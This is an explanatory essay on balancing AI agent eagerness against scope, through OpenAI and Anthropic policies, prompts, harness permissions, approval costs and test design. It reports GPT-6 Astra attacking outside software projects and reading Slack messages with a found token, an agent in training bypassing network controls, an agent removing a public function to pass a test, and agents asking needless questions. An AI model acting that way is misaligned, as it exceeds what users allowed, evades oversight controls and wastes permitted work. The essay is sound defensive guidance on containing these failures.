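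Within a task's scope, OpenAI wants agents to keep side effects small and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. An agent might make a backup or do a dry run before an irreversible step. If a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, it might offer to archive them instead. Some users would find this offer needless because they had explicitly asked for deletion.

OpenAI also tells its models to look past the literal wording and consider that the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not". An instruction that the model suspects is mistaken doesn't apply. An agent could misuse this exception to ignore a rule that gets in its way, such as the one about the public interface, by deciding that the developer didn't mean it. OpenAI reduces this risk by telling the model, when it suspects a mistake, to lean toward asking before it takes any action with serious downsides.

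Anthropic's constitution leaves more to Claude's judgment. Anthropic asks Claude to point out other bugs but not necessarily to fix them, so Claude could still make a fix that the user would obviously want. Under OpenAI's wording, the agent would need approval for the same fix unless the original request already implied it.

An agent that follows a strict rule is easier to predict and test than one that uses judgment, and the rule limits the harm if the agent is confident but wrong. However, an agent that follows the rule rigidly may ask about a typo on a line it is already editing. Using judgment avoids that question, but makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the agent broke a policy. The strict rule seems better for deletions and payments, where a mistake is serious, and judgment for edits that the user will review anyway.

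Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Under the Model Spec, a model should treat side effects as real even when it is probably in a simulation or a test. Yet UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, which had often considered that its environment might be simulated, sometimes attacked outside software projects. If that possibility made it willing to attack, it was acting against OpenAI's stated policy.

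The policies also change. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. It also revised the guidance on side effects, so the current rules may differ in detail from those of October 2025. Teams that build on the model can't edit these rules and can only learn its default behaviour and use prompts to specify the rest.

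### Prompts for more or less eagerness

In its guide to GPT-5, OpenAI defined agentic eagerness as the balance between "proactivity and awaiting explicit guidance". To make the model less eager, a developer could lower its reasoning effort, which affects how hard the model thinks and how readily it calls tools. The developer could also use the prompt to tell the model to stop searching once it can name the exact content to change, or to limit it to two tool calls. OpenAI recommended combining such a limit with permission to answer "even if it might not be fully correct", because otherwise the model may be unable to satisfy both the limit and the request.

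These controls limit how much an agent does, but not what kinds of actions it takes. An agent limited to two tool calls can still list a directory and delete it. Reasoning effort doesn't reliably control scope either, since it made almost no overall difference to how often agents overstepped in AuthorizationBench.

A developer could make GPT-5 more eager by raising the reasoning effort and adding a persistence prompt. OpenAI's sample prompt tells the model to keep going until it has resolved the request, never to hand the task back because it is uncertain, and not to ask the user to confirm assumptions, since it can always adjust later. Adjusting later works for a draft but not for a sent email or a deleted backup. OpenAI therefore also recommends varying by tool how uncertain the model must be before it asks the user. A shopping agent should need much less uncertainty to ask before paying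 than before searching, and a coding agent should ask more readily before deleting a file than before searching through text.

The Cursor team dealt with GPT-5's unnecessary questions by telling the model more about the product. The team explained in the prompt that code edits would appear as proposed changes that the user could reject, so the model should make them without first asking whether to proceed. This was good advice because the user could easily undo a mistake by rejecting the edit. In a harness that publishes each edit immediately, the same instruction would encourage the agent to risk mistakes that the user couldn't undo.

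The team also found that an instruction to be thorough when gathering information, which had helped older models, made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks when it already had enough information. After the team softened the wording, the model made better decisions about when to search.

### From procedures to outcomes

With GPT-5.5, OpenAI began to recommend that developers describe the result they want and let the model decide how to reach it. The sample customer service prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* defines success as deciding eligibility from the available policy and account data, completing any permitted action before replying, and asking for the smallest missing piece of information if the agent lacks evidence. OpenAI advises keeping words such as "always" and "never" for rules with no exceptions, and using decision rules for matters of judgment, such as when to search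 or ask. It explains that older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. OpenAI also describes GPT-5.5 as better at preserving constraints.

This advice appears to conflict with *From Plan to Action*, where all four models solved fewer problems without a plan. But those models were older or smaller, and each also solved some problems only when it had no plan. OpenAI's claim is plausible for a stronger model, though the guide gives no figures to support it.

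Dropping procedures is also risky, because sometimes the user wants the procedure itself. A bank that requires its agent to verify a caller's identity before discussing an account would not accept a correct answer given to an unverified caller. OpenAI allows for steps that are truly required. For each step in an old prompt, a developer could ask whether anybody would object to a good result reached without it. If so, the step is a constraint and should stay.

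OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that in a sample of the company's internal tests, coding agents with leaner system prompts scored about 10–15% higher, used 41–66% fewer tokens and cost 33–67% less to run. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and expects results to vary. It doesn't give the number of runs or say how much of the score, if any, depended on following instructions, so the gain might come entirely from agents finishing more tasks. In the "// @tracked" experiment, the length of an instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance. A shorter prompt could therefore help an agent finish more tasks at lower cost without improving how well it follows instructions.

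Long prompts can also contain contradictions that are hard to notice because each instruction looks sensible by itself. In an invented example from OpenAI's GPT-5 guide, one line forbids a medical scheduling assistant to book an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, and a later line tells it to assign urgent patients the earliest slot without contacting them. According to OpenAI, such a prompt does more harm to the performance of a model that follows instructions carefully, because the model spends effort trying to reconcile the two lines instead of picking one.

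OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as a model that can be proactive and persistent, and recommends telling it what each kind of request authorizes. The sample policy has three parts:

- If the user asks for an explanation, review, diagnosis or plan, the agent inspects the material and reports back without changing anything.
- If the user asks for a change or a fix, it makes the local changes within scope and runs harmless checks without asking.
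- It asks for confirmation before writing to external systems, destroying anything, buying anything or materially expanding the scope.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user asked which emails she could archive. Under this policy, she would have received a list. OpenAI advises stating such a policy once, because repeating "ask first" in several places can make the model request approval even for safe, expected steps.

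### Prompts that urge action

GPT-6 Astra has a greater tendency to ask, so OpenAI published prompts that encourage it to act without asking. In one sample, OpenAI tells the model to infer the user's intent, favour action and persist, except where a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. In another, it tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you" and "I want to" as instructions to do the work when they express a request for action.

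With that second prompt, a model that has learned to treat "can you" as a call to action might edit the code when a developer asks, "Can you see why the login test is failing?" Under the GPT-5.6 policy, this question is a request for a diagnosis. The developer could avoid the unwanted edit by combining the prompts, so that the agent acts on indirect requests for a change but only reports its findings when asked for information.

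OpenAI also suggests that Astra should finish all the authorized work before it asks for approval. An agent that wants to deploy a change would first write it, test it and prepare the deployment, so that the user has a concrete result to approve. This reduces interruptions and makes each approval better informed. But the work is wasted if the user rejects the whole idea, so this approach suits small tasks better than large ones.

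The same sample prompt exempts reversible tasks and read-only actions from approval, which is too permissive. Astra changed nothing when it used a secret token it had found to read Slack messages, but no reasonable user would have expected it to do that. A safer prompt would exempt only reading that is necessary for the task and uses access the user has given the agent.

OpenAI recommends stating that the user's explicit instructions take precedence over skill files. If a skill makes the model pause or leave work unfinished, the model should name the file and quote the line responsible. A developer whose old AGENTS.md file still tells agents to ask before touching the login folder could then see why the model stopped and easily remove the line. But if a company has put a rule in a skill to restrict its users, it would have to move that rule into its own developer message to keep users from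 overriding it.

OpenAI's guide to its newer models, *Using GPT-6.2*, still includes a prompt to prevent early stops. The guide reports that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Under the suggested prompt, the model should stop only for a significant change in scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision that the user needs to make, or an irreversible or destructive step. The model should also check that it has authorization and report its assumptions. This prompt is more careful than the GPT-5 persistence prompt, which instructed the model never to hand the task back because of uncertainty.

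Because defaults keep changing, a prompt that corrects one model can overcorrect the next. By July 2026, OpenAI had added separate guides for eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026). A team that changes models but keeps an old prompt encouraging persistence may push an already persistent model further.

Even a well-tuned prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it, because the prompt is only one part of the text the model processes. In the "// @tracked" experiment, about a third of the functions lacked the required comment. The clearest success was UK AISI's test, where more explicit instructions about internet access prevented nearly all of Astra's attacks. Astra still attacked in 0.4% of runs, which would mean 40 attacks in 10,000 runs under the same conditions.

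### Enforcement in the harness

A harness can check each tool call before running it and then allow it, refuse it or ask the user. A permission mode is a ready-made set of rules for making that choice. A cautious mode might let the agent read files but ask before every edit. A less cautious one might allow edits inside the project and ask only before deletions or network access, and the most permissive would run every call.

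A prompt reduces the number of times the agent attempts a forbidden action, while a harness reduces the share of attempts that succeed. If *a* is the share of runs with an attempt and *m* the share of attempts that get past the harness, then

$$\text{share of runs with a forbidden action} = a \times m$$

Suppose a prompt lowers *a*, the share of runs in which the agent attempts a forbidden action, to 2%, and *m*, the share of attempts the harness lets through, is 5%. The action then happens in 0.1% of runs. If the harness enforces the rule perfectly, *m* is zero and the action never happens, whether the agent misread the prompt, forgot it or ignored it.

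In practice, *m* depends on what the rule covers. A harness that blocks only the command rm won't stop an agent from deleting a file with a short Python script. Keeping the files on a read-only mount, a part of the file system where the operating system refuses all changes, is safer because it stops the script too. Similarly, an agent can't misuse an access token that was never on the machine. Restrictions can also have flaws. At OpenAI, for example, an agent in training got around the network controls. A persistent agent is more likely to find such flaws, so the two factors in the formula aren't fully independent.

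Restricting tools is often the simplest form of enforcement. OpenAI advises developers to give the model only the tools relevant to the task, which also keeps the prompt short. GPT-5.6 can write a program that calls several tools, but only those the developer has opted in. OpenAI recommends direct calls for any action that requires approval. A developer could therefore let the program search and filter records but allow payments only through direct calls.

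OpenAI's Model Spec connects its written policy to this kind of enforcement by proposing that the platform keep a structured record of the agreed scope, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, so that software can check and enforce it. Each scope should also have a timer, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. A program can enforce a budget of $4,000 exactly, but it can't enforce "near Canary Wharf" without a definition of "near", and it can't check "a hotel I would like".

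Users can also correct an agent while it works. With GPT-6, OpenAI lets an application send additional instructions during a run, and the model incorporates them without losing its completed work. This would have helped Breunig if he had noticed that Claude was changing several variables at once. But somebody has to be watching, and a correction can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra for misalignment runs asynchronously, so an alert may arrive after the action. Both methods are therefore better at limiting mistakes that take many steps than at preventing those that take only one.

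### The cost of asking for approval

Each approval prompt takes up the user's time. OpenAI also warns that too many requests about trivial actions can lead users to approve everything automatically, without checking it.

Fewer requests can therefore catch more mistakes. In an invented example, an agent takes 200 steps a day. If the harness asks about every step, careful reading at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes, so the user reads only one request in ten and approves the rest. The user then sees only 10% of the harmful steps before they run. Now suppose the harness asks only about the ten steps that are hardest to undo. These include 80% of the harmful steps, and the user reads nine requests in ten. The share of harmful steps that the user sees in time is

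$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$$

The user also spends less than five minutes reading. This depends on the harness choosing the right steps to ask about, because it runs the remaining 20% of harmful steps without asking.

Approval also works only if the user understands the request. Someone who hasn't read the script learns almost nothing from "Run cleanup.sh?" but needs only a few seconds to check a list of the three files it would delete. Cursor shows finished edits for the user to accept or reject, which works well for the same reason. Actions that take effect outside the editor need approval beforehand instead.

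### Settings for the login fix

The developer with the failing login test could use a prompt like this one:

> Fix the failing login test without changing the public interface. Keep every public function and its inputs as they are. You may edit code in the login folder and run the tests without asking. If more than one login test is failing, ask which one I mean, and continue with any work that doesn't depend on my answer. Do not delete existing files or open credentials. If you notice anything else worth changing, mention it in your final message.

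The harness could enforce part of it with these permissions:

| Action | Harness response |
|---|---|
| Read project files | Allow, except for credentials |
| Edit code in the login folder | Allow |
| Edit other files | Ask |
| Run the tests | Allow, in a container without network access |
| Delete a file that existed before the run | Refuse |
| Finish the task | Rerun the login tests and compare the public functions with the original list |

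The last check would catch the agent that removed a public function, even though the login test passed. The harness could then return the work to the agent with the name of the missing function. The check would not catch a function that kept its name and inputs but returned something different, unless another test covered that behaviour.

The harness would also protect the old credentials file, as long as the restriction applies to the files and not just to the delete command. Otherwise the agent could write and run a test that deletes the file, since the harness allows it to run tests.

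Preventing the agent from silently choosing between two failing tests is harder. No tool call reveals that the agent has made an assumption, so prevention depends almost entirely on the prompt, which works only if the agent notices the second failure. Rerunning both tests at the end gives some protection, because the harness would report that one still fails.

The prompt removes the agent's reason for stopping to ask whether it could edit the faulty line. The permissions remove the harness's own request for approval, but they can't make the model act. A harness could automatically send the agent back to work whenever a login test still fails, but it would do so even when the agent had stopped for a good reason, such as a fix that requires a new public function.

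The model's defaults determine what the agent does in cases that neither the prompt nor the permissions cover. For example, if the agent finds an unrelated bug in the login folder, the harness allows an edit, and only the last sentence of the prompt and the model's training discourage it.

### Testing a setting

A team could check whether its prompt sets the balance well by testing the agent on perhaps 100 tasks built from the team's own past work, since the prompt's wording alone won't show this. Some tasks should be clear requests with constraints, some should have a real ambiguity, and some should tempt the agent to overstep, for example by including a stale backup it might delete without being asked. An agent that never asks questions would look ideal if no tasks were ambiguous, and the clear tasks help show how often it asks needlessly.

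Before any runs, the team should write down each task's requirements, its authorized actions and the questions that a sensible agent might ask. A person or a simulated user then answers the agent's questions, so that asking doesn't automatically lead to failure. For each setting, the team reports four measures:

- The pass rate, from checks that the agent can't see.
- The follow rate, including requirements about how to do the work.
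- Overeager actions per 100 runs, from a log that covers built-in tools as well as shell commands.
- Needless questions per 100 runs, including stops where the agent already had permission for the next step.

The table gives invented results for three settings with the same model.

| Setting | Pass rate | Follow rate | Overeager actions | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence prompt, no approvals | 84% | 90% | 9 | 2 |
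| "Ask first" repeated throughout the prompt | 76% | 95% | 2 | 41 |
| One short policy, with restricted permissions | 83% | 95% | 2 | 8 |

A team that looked only at the pass rate would choose the first setting. The short policy is a Pareto improvement on the repeated "ask first", since it is better on two measures and equal on the others. Choosing between the short policy and the persistence prompt requires a judgment about what each fault costs. Suppose each run has four requirements, a failed task costs 30 minutes, a broken requirement 15, an overeager action 60 and a needless question 10. For 100 runs, the persistence prompt then costs

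$$16 \times 30 + 40 \times 15 + 9 \times 60 + 2 \times 10 = 1{,}640 \text{ minutes}$$

The same calculation gives 1,550 minutes for the repeated "ask first" and 1,010 for the short policy. A team that uses different values in the calculation might rank them differently. A single average for overeager actions can also mislead, because it counts an unwanted comment the same as a deleted database.

The third setting changes both the prompt and the permissions, so the team couldn't tell from these results which change helped. OpenAI advises removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests. The team should also count the actions that the harness blocked. If the agent attempts as many deletions as before and the harness blocks them all, the count of overeager actions falls to zero, but the agent is no more careful and will overstep again wherever the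 permissions have a gap.

Small differences may be noise. With three runs of each task, or 300 in all, the one-point gap in pass rate between the persistence prompt and the short policy amounts to three runs. Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If an agent deletes nothing important in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a 1% risk produces no deletions in 300 runs about 5% of the time:

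$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater than it would be if they were. However good the test results look, the team would still need the harness to block any action that must never happen.
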